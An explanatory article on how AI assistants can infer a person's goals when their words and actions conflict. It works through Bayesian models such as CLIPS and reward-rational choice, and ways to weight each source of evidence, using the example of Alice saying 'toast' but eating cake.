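# Weighting a speaker's words against their actions when the two conflict

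## The problem of a person who says one thing and does another

A system that tries to work out what a person wants has two main sources of evidence: what the person says and what the person does. These usually agree. In a word–action conflict, the person's statements, taken alone, favour one goal, while their behaviour, taken alone, favours another. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about which to believe. Designers of AI assistants now face the question in practice, because assistants take instructions from people and may also have a record of what those people choose.

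*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman called Alice who says she wants avocado toast, the healthy option, but almost always eats cake. The paper gives two possible explanations: she wants cake and only said she wanted toast to impress her friends, or she wants to eat healthily and eats cake in moments of weakness. Her statement and her behavior fit both explanations, so they don't show whether her words or her actions are misleading.

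### Goals, evidence and Bayes' rule

A goal, here, is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about, such as having eaten a healthy lunch. Nobody can observe Alice's goal. An observer can only list the goals she might have and give each a probability. The probabilities held before any evidence comes in are the prior. The likelihood is how probable a given utterance or action is if the person has a given goal. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the observer ends up with once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule says how to get there:

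P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the observer thinks Alice is equally likely to want toast or cake, and that she would say "toast" nine times in ten if she wanted toast and one time in ten if she wanted cake. If she says "toast", the observer should put the probability that she wants it at 90%. Now suppose the observer thinks she is trying to impress the friends she is talking to, and would say "toast" nine times in ten whichever she wanted. The probability then stays at 50%, because she is equally likely to say "toast" either way. How much the observer can learn from what Alice says therefore depends on what the observer assumes about how she talks.

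### From goals to choices

Actions need a similar assumption. It would be too strict to assume that people always take the best option, since a single slip would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual rule lets people make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is how well it can be expected to serve the goal. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the chance of an error approaches zero. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list several justifications for the rule, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. One derives it as the distribution that assumes least beyond certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. Another derives it from an agent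 that must spend energy to find out which option is best. Researchers have also applied the rule to utterances, treating what to say as another choice the person makes.

When an action is one step in a longer course, the observer has to think about plans. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) modelled a figure moving through a maze, where every step carries a small penalty until the figure reaches its goal. Steps along a short path therefore have a higher value than detours. In inverse planning, the observer works back from the steps to the goal that would make them a sensible plan. In one experiment, 16 people watched such figures and rated three possible destinations. Their ratings were uncertain early on and became more certain once the figure took a step that was efficient for only one destination. The model's predictions closely matched these ratings,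 so people seem to reason in something like this way, at least about very simple mazes.

If the lunch that fits Alice's goal has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0, the rule predicts that she will choose the fitting one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 3. Each cake she eats multiplies the odds in favour of the cake goal by e^β, and each toast divides them by the same amount. When β = 1, that factor is about 2.7, so nine cakes and one toast over ten lunches bring the odds to e^8, or roughly 3,000 to 1 for cake.

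That is surprisingly high confidence to draw from ten lunches, especially with a β that makes Alice rather careless. It arises because the rule allows only random error, and with two options, no β of zero or above makes the worse option more likely than the better one. Even if Alice chose at random, she would eat cake only half the time. The rule therefore makes it very unlikely that someone who wants toast would nearly always eat cake, and lowering β doesn't help much. But a temptation that returns every lunchtime isn't random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same objection more generally. They argue that human departures from the best choice are systematic, so a model that adds only noise will lead to wrong inferences from them. For instance, people misjudge small and large probabilities and respond to how a choice is framed.

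### Stated and revealed preference

Economists call what a person says they want a stated preference, and what their choices suggest they want a revealed preference. Traditionally economists trusted the choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this had a lot to do with measurement. Earlier economists had explained decisions by the pleasure people expected from them, but nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states at all. An observer can see choices and at least check whether they are consistent with one another.

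Most economists did not go as far as Samuelson, though the philosopher Hausman (2012) quotes two who in 2008 still treated "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. The more consequential step was to infer people's welfare from their choices. Dalton and Ghosal describe standard normative economics as assuming that the preferences a person's choices reveal also represent that person's best interests.

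The economist Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that inferring preferences from choices presumes too little, because choice is not the only source of information about what people prefer or what is good for them. He argued that it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be just one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing. She takes nothing out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, so her refusal is little evidence of whether she wanted the apple.

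The β rule also has trouble explaining Erna's choices. Under that rule, the odds between the apple and nothing depend only on the values of those two options, so adding an orange should not change them. A modeller can fix this by letting the apple's value depend on whether it is the last one, but that requires knowledge of manners that the choices alone didn't provide. The same gap between choice and welfare exists online. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without the click benefiting them or reflecting their values.

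Sen's argument removes a reason for ignoring what people say, but it does not make their words trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a person's answer when asked what they prefer can be treated either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. Bayes' rule can accommodate either view, since the difference is in how strongly the observer expects the answer to vary with the person's goal.

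### Three things an observer may want to know

"What Alice wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI system might try to align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. An observer who knows only what Alice says and what she eats for lunch can use a coarser division into what she is trying to do now, what she wants the assistant to do, and what she would endorse on reflection. The same conflict between her words and actions can have a different resolution for each.

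The first question is what Alice is trying to do now. It is noon, she is walking towards the counter, and the observer wants to predict what she will pick up. The answer is cake whether she was showing off to her friends or is about to give in to temptation, and that prediction rests almost entirely on her past choices.

Suppose instead that Alice has told an assistant to order her avocado toast. The nine cakes are good evidence of what she chooses when cake is in front of her, but she may have handed over the ordering to avoid that choice. Even if she is showing off to her friends, she may want toast to arrive if they are at the table. An assistant that ordered cake would have correctly predicted what she would choose herself, but it would still have got her request wrong. Gabriel warns against taking instructions too literally, as in the story of King Midas, and argues that an assistant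 has to grasp the intention behind the words. But Alice's past lunches are weak evidence that she intends cake when she asks for toast.

What Alice would endorse on reflection is harder to determine, because it depends on why her words and actions conflict. If she gives in to temptation, she would presumably endorse the toast, but if she was showing off, she would probably endorse the cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition of a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation, "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". Neither words nor actions show these preferences directly, and there is no easy way to calculate them from the preferences a person has now. A system that aims at them must, as Gabriel puts it, apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, which gives the filter's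 designer considerable influence over what the system concludes Alice wants.

Whether toast would be good for her is a separate question, which Gabriel categorizes under interests. A person can be calm, informed and logical and still want something harmful.

### Real and apparent conflict

Many conflicts between a speaker's words and actions are only apparent. A reasonable test is whether any single goal makes both the words and the actions fairly likely. If one does, there is no real conflict. If every goal the observer has considered makes either the words or the actions very unlikely, the conflict is real or the observer has overlooked a goal.

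Often a person's words are just incomplete. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and ends up with an extremely long layover. Suppose this traveller has always paid extra to avoid long layovers. Taken literally, the request contradicts those past choices. But both are consistent with wanting a cheap flight with a bearable connection, and the traveller mentioned only the price. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman for the point that intentions are typically partial and that people fill in the details as needed.

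Vague words cause a different problem, because the observer has to decide what would count as acting on them. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared how much 1,396 people said seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them with the ratings the same people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The more someone said an attribute mattered, the more their ratings rewarded models that other participants considered good at it. Their ratings showed no such link with text proxies, which are measurable features of the wording that stand in for the attribute. A researcher with only the proxies would have reported that people fail to reward what they claim to value. Some of this apparent inconsistency probably arises because the proxies don't capture what people mean by the attribute, though the result would also fit people who don't know which concrete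 features please them.

Sometimes a person's words and actions seem to conflict because they concern different steps of the same plan. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Suppose she had just said she was going to the station. An observer who allows her only one fixed goal has to treat the turn as noise and conclude that she has a low β. Baker and colleagues also built a version of their model in which people can have subgoals on the way to a final goal, such as dropping off a letter. In that version, the turn makes sense and her statement about the station is still true.

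An observer who can add errands and unspoken conditions at will can reconcile any statement with any behaviour. Prior probabilities limit this. Baker and colleagues give subgoals their own prior, so an errand becomes the better explanation for a detour only when noise alone would be unlikely enough to produce it.

The conflict between Alice's words and her choices seems real. "Avocado toast" is not vague, and a goal that made it natural to ask for toast and then eat cake nine days in ten would be strange. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that a method that confidently infers toast from her words and one that confidently infers cake from her choices cannot both be right, so at least one must rest on a misspecified model, meaning that its assumptions about how people speak or act are wrong in a way that matters. This follows only if both methods are meant to infer the same thing. The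 first could be right about what Alice would endorse on reflection while the second is right about what she will eat today. When both methods do have the same target, Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the system spread its probability over more possible goals than choose between the two methods.

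## How a joint model combines an utterance with observed actions

An observer who has one likelihood for Alice's words and another for her choices can multiply them. The models in this section derive both likelihoods from a single model of a person who forms a plan, acts on it and tells someone part of it. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) presents such a model for an onlooker inferring people's goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) turns it into an assistant called CLIPS.

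### From a goal to a plan and a sentence

Both models use a puzzle on a small grid, in which a human player wants one of four coloured gems and a robot helps. Some gems are behind coloured doors. A key opens only doors of its own colour and disappears after one use. The players can pass keys to each other, but only the human may pick up a gem. The observer sees the whole grid and every move, and has to work out which gem the human wants.

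The model describes how the evidence could have come about. It first draws a goal, with each gem equally likely. A planning program then finds the lowest-cost joint plan for the two players to get that gem, where most moves cost one unit and waiting costs a little less. Ying and colleagues treat the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan. They admit this is odd, since an agent that already knew the plan would have no reason to announce it, but this simplification saves the observer from working out what each player believes about the other.

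The players then act on the plan nearly optimally. They choose moves by the same β rule, with a move's value set by the total effort of the easiest plan that begins with it. A step in the wrong direction typically wastes two units of effort, one to take it and one to undo it. At β = 1, the setting that best matched people's own guesses overall, such a step is about one-seventh as likely as a step along the easiest route.

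The sentence comes from the same plan. The model takes the most efficient version of that plan and keeps only the steps worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key, but not walking. The researchers chose by hand which kinds of step count. A language model, given a few worked examples, then puts the remaining steps into words. If the plan calls for the robot to hand over a blue key, the result might be "Hand me the blue key."

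To infer a goal, though, the observer uses the language model to score the player's sentence rather than write one. For each gem, the observer works out the plan, picks out the salient steps and has the model estimate how probable the player's sentence would be as a way of expressing them. Ying and colleagues used Curie, a version of GPT-3, for this. They found its probabilities reasonably well calibrated and didn't need the fluency of a larger model.

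### Multiplying the evidence

The posterior is then a product:

P(goal | utterance, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(utterance | plan) × P(action 1 | plan) × … × P(action t | plan)

The plan is the one the model computed for that goal. The formula has one factor for the sentence and one for every action, so the observer can multiply in each new action as it occurs.

In one of the puzzles, the player can walk straight to the green gem, but doors block the way to the other three. The player says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Before anyone has moved, the model raises the probability that the player wants yellow or blue, the gems closer to the blue door. It lowers the probability of green, because a player who wanted green would not need help, and of red, because a player who wanted red would have asked for the red door. The robot's and player's later moves resolve the remaining uncertainty.

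Ying and colleagues tested the model on 20 episodes and asked 120 people to make the same guesses. Half of these people saw the instruction and half saw only the moves. The model's probabilities correlated with the average human guess at 0.965 with the instruction and 0.925 without it. Before any movement, the model gave the true gem a probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25, the chance level, without it. The gap narrowed to 0.65 against 0.55 by the middle of the episode and 0.99 against 0.98 by the end. In these puzzles, the instruction mainly helped the observer identify the gem sooner and made little difference by the end.

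### From an onlooker to an assistant

CLIPS has to help while the player is still on the way to the goal, so it can't wait to see all of the player's actions. This changes the inference in a few ways.

An onlooker can infer the human's goal from both players' moves, but an assistant should not treat its own moves as evidence. If a robot assistant has been standing still and infers the goal from everyone's actions, including its own, it will favour goals for which the human needs no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore include only the human's actions in the product.

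CLIPS also drops the earlier model's assumption that the sentence expresses every salient step the plan assigns to the robot. In the gridworld, the player instead mentions a random selection of up to three salient steps, which can include the player's own, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" The assistant adds up the probability of the sentence over every selection that could have produced it. Because a request can leave out steps, CLIPS fetches both red keys when a player needs two but asks for one.

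Once it has a posterior over the possible goals, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost across them. In one example, a player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS opens the door that leads to both of the likely gems, even though the other door is a quicker way to the likelier gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and 25 in a simulated household, with tasks such as setting a table. In the gridworld, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, against 0.55 for a version that used only the instruction and 0.31 for one that used only the actions. One hundred people who saw the same problems averaged 0.67. In the household, the three versions scored 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25.

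The combination clearly beats either source alone, but the low score for actions is weak evidence about how informative actions are in general, because each gridworld problem stops when the player speaks, often with most of the journey still to come. In the earlier study, where observers saw the completed journey, actions alone raised the probability of the true goal to 0.98. The researchers also designed the two sources to complement each other by varying what an observer could learn from each.

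### When the product removes a conflict

In one of the gridworld problems, the player asks for a yellow key while walking to pick up a red one. An observer would see a conflict between the player's words and actions if they took the request as a sign that the player wanted something behind a yellow door, and the walk as a sign that the player wanted something behind a red one.

CLIPS compares plans for reaching gems, and a plan can have the player fetch one key while the robot fetches the other. It narrows the goal to the three gems on the left of the grid and has the robot pick up the yellow key on that side. It never determines which of the three gems the player wants, but that isn't necessary at this point.

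Multiplication produces this result because it favours goals that make both pieces of evidence fairly likely. Suppose one goal gives the request and the walk a probability of 0.5 each, while another gives the request 0.9 and the walk only 0.05. The products are 0.25 and 0.045, so the first goal comes out more than five times as probable, although the second explains the request better. The model therefore applies the previous section's test for apparent conflict without any special rule, as long as a goal on the list fits both the request and the walk.

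### When no goal fits both

Alice's lunches have no such goal. As before, suppose toast and cake start at 0.5 each, and her saying "toast" favours toast by 9 to 1. Suppose also that at each lunch she picks the food that fits her goal with probability 0.8, which is a β of about 1.4. Each cake she eats then favours cake by 4 to 1.

After the sentence alone, the probability of toast is 0.90. After one cake, the odds are 9 to 4 and the probability is 0.69. After a second, the odds are 9 to 16 and the probability is 0.36, so the observer no longer believes her. After a third, the odds are 9 to 64 and the probability is 0.12.

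To save computing time when deciding how to help, CLIPS also ignores any goal with a probability below 0.02. Alice's toast would drop below that threshold at the fifth cake, and from then on the assistant would plan as though she had never mentioned it.

The conclusion against Alice's words may be right, but the model reaches it quickly because of three features of the calculation that have little to do with her.

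### Counting the same habit many times

The formula multiplies the actions' likelihoods on the assumption that the actions are independent given the plan. Each cake therefore counts as separate evidence, as if Alice had reconsidered the question each time.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives an example in which the β rule fits people badly. Someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. When the goal is known, the β rule's prediction for the fifth day doesn't depend on the first four, so it still confidently predicts route B. Most people would predict A. Habits and fixed biases make a person's mistakes resemble one another, so each mistake after the first adds little new information.

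Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to model a person as choosing a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, with better policies more likely than worse ones. A person with a slightly bad policy then makes the same mistake every day. In a cooperative cooking game, this model predicted real players' actions far better than the ordinary β rule did. The players' goal was known, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can infer an unknown one, though Laidlaw and Dragan hope it will. *MindZero* (2026) also models a person's past behaviour jointly, using a language model trained to output possible goals and their probabilities directly.

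CLIPS solves a small part of this problem. It starts with a range of values for β and updates them separately for each goal as it observes actions. If Alice wants toast but keeps eating cake, she must be careless, so the next cake is less surprising. For example, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that she picks her lunch at random, and that otherwise she picks the fitting one 95% of the time. The first cake still favours cake as her goal by 4 to 1, but later ones count for less. At the other extreme, suppose she chose one lunch at the start, with the same 4 to 1 odds that it fits her goal, and has repeated it ever since.

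| How her choices are related | Toast after 1 cake | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Linked by an unknown β | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| One habit, repeated | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When β is unknown, the observer's belief that Alice wants toast falls more slowly, but it keeps falling because each further cake still nearly halves the odds for toast. If the cakes all come from one habit, however, six of them are no more evidence than one, and the observer still believes her. This probably gives her words too much weight, since she has had six chances to choose otherwise. After six lunches, the observer could be nearly certain that she wants cake or moderately confident that she wants toast, depending only on how the observer assumes her choices are related.

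The same applies to repeated statements. If Alice said "toast" before each of three lunches and ate cake at all three, the independent version would cube the 9 to 4 odds and raise the probability of toast to 0.92 because she repeated herself. This issue doesn't arise in the gridworld problems, which allow the player only one instruction, but there seems to be little reason for a real assistant to believe people in proportion to how often they speak.

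### What disappears in the division

The last step of the calculation divides each goal's score by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This throws away information about whether any goal explained the evidence well.

An observer might trust both sources much more, so that the sentence and each lunch favour the matching goal by 99 to 1. Alice says "toast" and eats one cake. The sentence has a probability of 0.99 if she wants toast and 0.01 if she wants cake, and the lunch has a probability of 0.01 if she wants toast and 0.99 if she wants cake. Both goals therefore give the combined evidence a probability of about 0.01, and after the division each goal has a probability of 0.5. These are the same probabilities the observer held before Alice said or did anything, even though the conflict between two trusted sources is a good reason to think that something in the model is wrong.

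The problem is hard to see in the original numbers for another reason too. After three cakes, the cake goal has a high probability, 0.88, even though under that goal Alice's actual words and actions are nine times less likely than three cakes and the word "cake" would have been. The probability is high only because the toast goal fits her words and actions even worse.

CLIPS rescales its weights at every step, so the final posterior doesn't show whether their total was low. A designer could keep the total and treat a very low value as a warning, but a fixed threshold wouldn't work. Any particular ten-word sentence is improbable, even if it expresses the plan perfectly, since the speaker could have worded it in many other ways. The designer would have to compare the total with the totals the model usually gives when people's words and actions agree.

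### The weight hidden in the language model

The 9 to 1 ratio for Alice's sentence was an assumption. If her lunch were set up as a CLIPS problem, the corresponding number would come from the language model.

If Alice wants cake, her plan has no step that involves toast, so every request she could draw from it is for cake. The sentence "Get me some toast" can then have a probability above zero only because the language model assigns some chance to a speaker saying "toast" when they mean cake. The size of that chance depends on how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and the model includes nothing about Alice, her friends or her honesty.

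For CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or please users. They preferred these models for their "more diffuse probabilities", since the further training can make a model overconfident. This is a sensible precaution against misreading an unusual phrasing, but more diffuse probabilities also make each sentence count for less against the actions. The paper doesn't discuss the choice as a decision about how far to trust what people say.

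The researchers wanted sharper probabilities for a rival system that took instructions literally and ignored the player's actions. In the gridworld, they used a model with further training. OpenAI later withdrew that model, so in the household problems they imitated its effect by setting a base model's temperature to 0.5. Temperature flattens or sharpens a language model's probabilities, and a value of 0.5 squares and rescales them.

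If "toast" and "cake" were the only two words Alice could say, that change would turn 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. After three cakes, the probability that she wants toast would be 0.56 instead of 0.12. The system would reach the opposite conclusion from the same words and lunches because of a setting that most engineers would consider a detail of the language model. OpenAI has also withdrawn Curie, the language model used for the gridworld results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a replacement to give similar results. They may well be right for ambiguous requests, but when a speaker's words and actions conflict, changing the language model could change which of the two outweighs the other.

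A joint model always gives a speaker's words some reliability weight, even if no one chose it. It would be better to set or learn that weight explicitly.

### One sincere speaker with one plan

Both models assume that the player's sentence describes part of the plan the player is acting on. Neither can represent a speaker who wants to mislead the listener, or one who sincerely announces a plan and then fails to follow it. These are the two explanations of Alice's lunches from the previous section, showing off and giving in to temptation. Without them, the models can explain the conflict between her request and her lunches only as careless choices or odd wording.

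A joint model that assumes a single goal behind a speaker's words and actions can't distinguish what Alice is about to do from what she wants the assistant to do. Suppose that after three cakes she asks CLIPS to get her toast. If bringing cake when she wants toast is as bad as bringing toast when she wants cake, CLIPS will bring cake.

Ying and colleagues found that the inference could go wrong when the player stood idle for a few extra turns. They also note that real speakers may forget to mention a step or may describe a plan that isn't the best one. The problems they raise are all mistakes that an honest speaker could make.

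Judging by the conditions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list, none of the test problems was meant to break the assumption. No condition has a player ask for something they don't want, or say one thing and set out to do another. The gridworld instructions could be ambiguous or partial, could mention one player's actions or both, and could leave the goal more or less open. The household instructions could be vague about the number or type of items, and some players gave more than one instruction. Ying and colleagues wrote the instructions for their 20 episodes to go with action sequences that all ended at the team's gem, and describe the set as a range of cooperative scenarios. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have published the actions and utterances for every CLIPS problem along with their code, so anyone can check the individual items. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence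 via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, also presents CLIPS as a way to infer goals from ambiguous instructions, which fairly describes what the tests cover.

The closest case to an exception is the one gridworld problem in which CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. The player's moves were poor ones for the gem the player wanted, and CLIPS took them at face value and confidently gave the wrong help. A version that sampled goals in proportion to their probability sometimes helped correctly. When CLIPS kept updating as the player moved, it chose the right help in every gridworld problem. Further observation corrects this kind of mistake because the player's later moves lead to the gem, but it would not help with Alice, because her later moves lead to more cake.

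Newer systems have kept the assumption. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build a structure together while each sees only their own view of the target. The formula treats the person's action and message on each turn as one piece of evidence and updates the probability of each possible target by Bayes' rule, using a language model in place of the likelihood function. All five participants in the pilot study were trying to finish the structure.

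Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that listens to stated preferences such as "sweet" or "breakfast" and watches the cook. To choose its next step, it adds up scores for the likely dishes and for the stated preferences, each with a weight that the designer can adjust. In 967 simulated sessions without clarifying questions, the robot made 4.9 mistakes on average, against 11.8 for a version that used only actions and 13.4 for another system that inferred goals only from dialogue. But the simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds, and the researchers always picked a dish that matched both of the cook's stated preferences. They list changing goals and imperfect behaviour as future work.

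*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a set of 900 questions about pairs of people in a simulated home, includes speakers who mislead. In one question, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. The reader is asked to assume that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so she must be trying to hinder him. Without that assumption, she might be mistaken, and the reader couldn't tell which from her words or his search. Every question includes such an assumption, because otherwise several combinations of belief and motive would often fit the same scene equally well.

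## Setting or learning how much each source of evidence counts

A designer needs a common scale for words and actions to decide how far a system should trust what people say. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one. It treats almost any behavior that carries information about a goal as a noisy choice from a set of options, and applies the β rule to all of it.

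### Speech as one more noisy choice

To apply the rule, the observer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the paths they could have shown. When they push a moving robot arm to correct it, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the path the arm would then follow. When they speak, the options are the instructions they could have given, and each instruction stands for all the behaviours that would comply with it.

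The rule "Do not go into the water" is evidence for a goal that involves going somewhere by a dry route. A robot that never moves would also comply, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so.

The likelihoods multiply as they do in CLIPS, except that each kind of evidence can now have its own β:

P(evidence | goal) = product over every piece i of exp(βᵢ × value of the option chosen) / Σ exp(βᵢ × value of each option)

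Each β then acts as a reliability weight. For Alice, odds of 9 to 1 from her sentence correspond to a β of 2.2 for words, and odds of 4 to 1 from each lunch correspond to a β of 1.4 for actions. The logarithm of the odds for toast starts at 2.2 and falls by 1.4 with each cake. Her sentence counts as much as about 1.6 lunches, so the observer still believed her after one cake but not after two.

In the formula, a sentence's value depends only on what it would get the robot to do, so whatever Alice gains by impressing her friends is left out. Jeon and colleagues warn of a related problem. The observer usually has to guess the set of options and may get it wrong.

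### Measuring β on goals the observer already knows

The formula doesn't specify the βs. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier researchers mostly left β at 1 or used a single value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β by giving a person a known goal, collecting feedback, and choosing the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer unknown goals.

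Their simulations used a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours, and each goal was a set of rewards for stepping on each colour. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known goals, then five on an unknown one. The feedback was a demonstration, a comparison between two paths, or a decision about when to stop the robot. The researchers scored each inference by its regret, which is 0 if a robot acting on the inferred goal does as well as one acting on the true goal, and 1 if it does no better than a robot moving at random.

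When the simulated person was very error-prone, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and about the same as the true β. This is unsurprising because the simulated person followed the β rule exactly.

A harder test used simulated people with systematic biases. For people who were both short-sighted and swayed by the most intense moments of an experience, regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted one. It was 0.05 for a system given the exact biases. Fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When that bias was strong, no combination of goal and β matched their behaviour well, and all the candidate goals matched it about equally badly. When people were extremely short-sighted, many goals matched their behaviour well, so the system couldn't identify the right one.

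Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. They made demonstrations deliberately difficult by having participants steer with the arrow keys at six steps a second and keep moving if they pressed nothing. Participants had unlimited time for comparisons. The screen showed the goal throughout, and the researchers tested each of five goals using a β fitted on the other four.

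The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and most clearly when the system could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the smallest p-value probably overstates how certain the result is.

This kind of calibration could easily backfire with Alice. Suppose the researchers asked her to pretend she wanted toast and then offered her both lunches. She would pick toast every time, and they would fit a high β to her actions. Every time she chose cake for real afterwards, that choice would count even more strongly against her words. The test would measure how well she can carry out an assigned goal, which has little to do with how well she resists cake when she is hungry. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that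 their method assumes researchers can make a person adopt a chosen goal, and say that an observer could instead fit β while averaging over the goals the person might have.

### Why a low estimate is usually safer

When a good estimate isn't available, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. They support this with three short proofs.

One proof shows that the observer grows more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0, the evidence changes nothing. As β approaches infinity, the observer rules out every goal for which the person's choice wasn't the best one. Another proof shows that if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true goal falls exponentially with the assumed β. For example, if the person picks an option worth one unit less than the best, the likelihood of their true goal is at most 0.37 when the observer assumes β = 1 and at most 0.007 when β = 5.

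The remaining proof is meant to show that a low β does no harm when the person makes no mistakes, because the true goal is still among the most likely ones. This holds for Alice, who has only two opposite goals, but not in general. A rival goal that makes the same choice best by a wider margin will have a higher likelihood than the true goal at any finite β above zero. The simulations support the advice better. With short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default method closer to the fitted one, and raising it to 5 made the default method worse.

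When words and actions conflict, though, the advice to "err on the low side" is incomplete, because underestimating only one β means trusting the other source more. Halving both of Alice's βs after three cakes raises the probability of toast from 0.12 to 0.27, so the observer still favours cake. Halving only the β for her actions raises it to 0.53, so the observer favours toast.

Ghosal and colleagues found that a system that chooses which feedback to ask for can learn less if it misjudges how reliable people are at giving each kind. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A system that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, asked for the wrong kind of feedback, and learned less.

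They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when both have the same β, as long as it is low. A careless demonstrator can take many uninformative paths, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, which differ in a useful way. One direct question may therefore reveal more about an erratic person than further watching.

### Weighting by the system's own uncertainty

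*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of what kinds of situation are good, and comparisons between such descriptions. The tests used ten simulated environments, mostly involving walking or driving. Adding noise on a comparable scale affected descriptions least, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy.

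Metz and colleagues then combined the six kinds of feedback, giving each more weight when the system was more certain about what it had learned from it. The combination matched the best single kind in one environment, but in another it did no better than the average kind and sometimes did worse.

This method is appealing because it needs no calibration, but the system's uncertainty is a poor measure of a person's reliability. If Alice said "toast" a thousand times to impress people, a model trained on her statements would predict with high confidence that she wants toast, and the method would give her statements a high weight. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because all their feedback came from the same underlying goal with random noise added.

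### Shrinking evidence or doubting it

Suppose a designer has decided to trust a source less. There are two common ways to do it, and they behave quite differently.

Raising a source's likelihood to a power below one makes that source count for less. Alice's three choices of cake favour the cake goal by 64 to 1, and an exponent of 0.5 reduces this to 8 to 1. Her sentence favours toast by 9 to 1, so the overall odds are 64 to 9 for cake without the exponent and 9 to 8 for toast with it. In a choice between two options like Alice's, this exponent has the same effect as halving β. It also has the same effect as counting the three lunches as one and a half, so this method suits evidence that partly repeats itself, such as habitual choices.

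A mixture assumes that the source is sometimes uninformative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice's sentence has nothing to do with her goal, in which case she says "toast" half the time. The probability of hearing "toast" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if she wants toast and 0.18 if she wants cake, so her sentence favors toast by about 4.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

The difference between an exponent and a mixture matters most when a source seems very clear. Suppose a sentence favoured toast by 10,000 to 1. An exponent of 0.5 would still leave odds of 100 to 1, but the mixture would cap them at 9 to 1 because it includes a 20% chance that the sentence is uninformative. A mixture can also respond to conflict, while an exponent stays where the designer set it. After three cakes, the probability that Alice's sentence was uninformative rises from 20% to 53%.

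| Treatment after "toast" and three cakes | Probability of toast |
|---|---|
| No discount | 0.12 |
| Exponent of 0.5 on her words | 0.04 |
| Exponent of 0.5 on her lunches | 0.53 |
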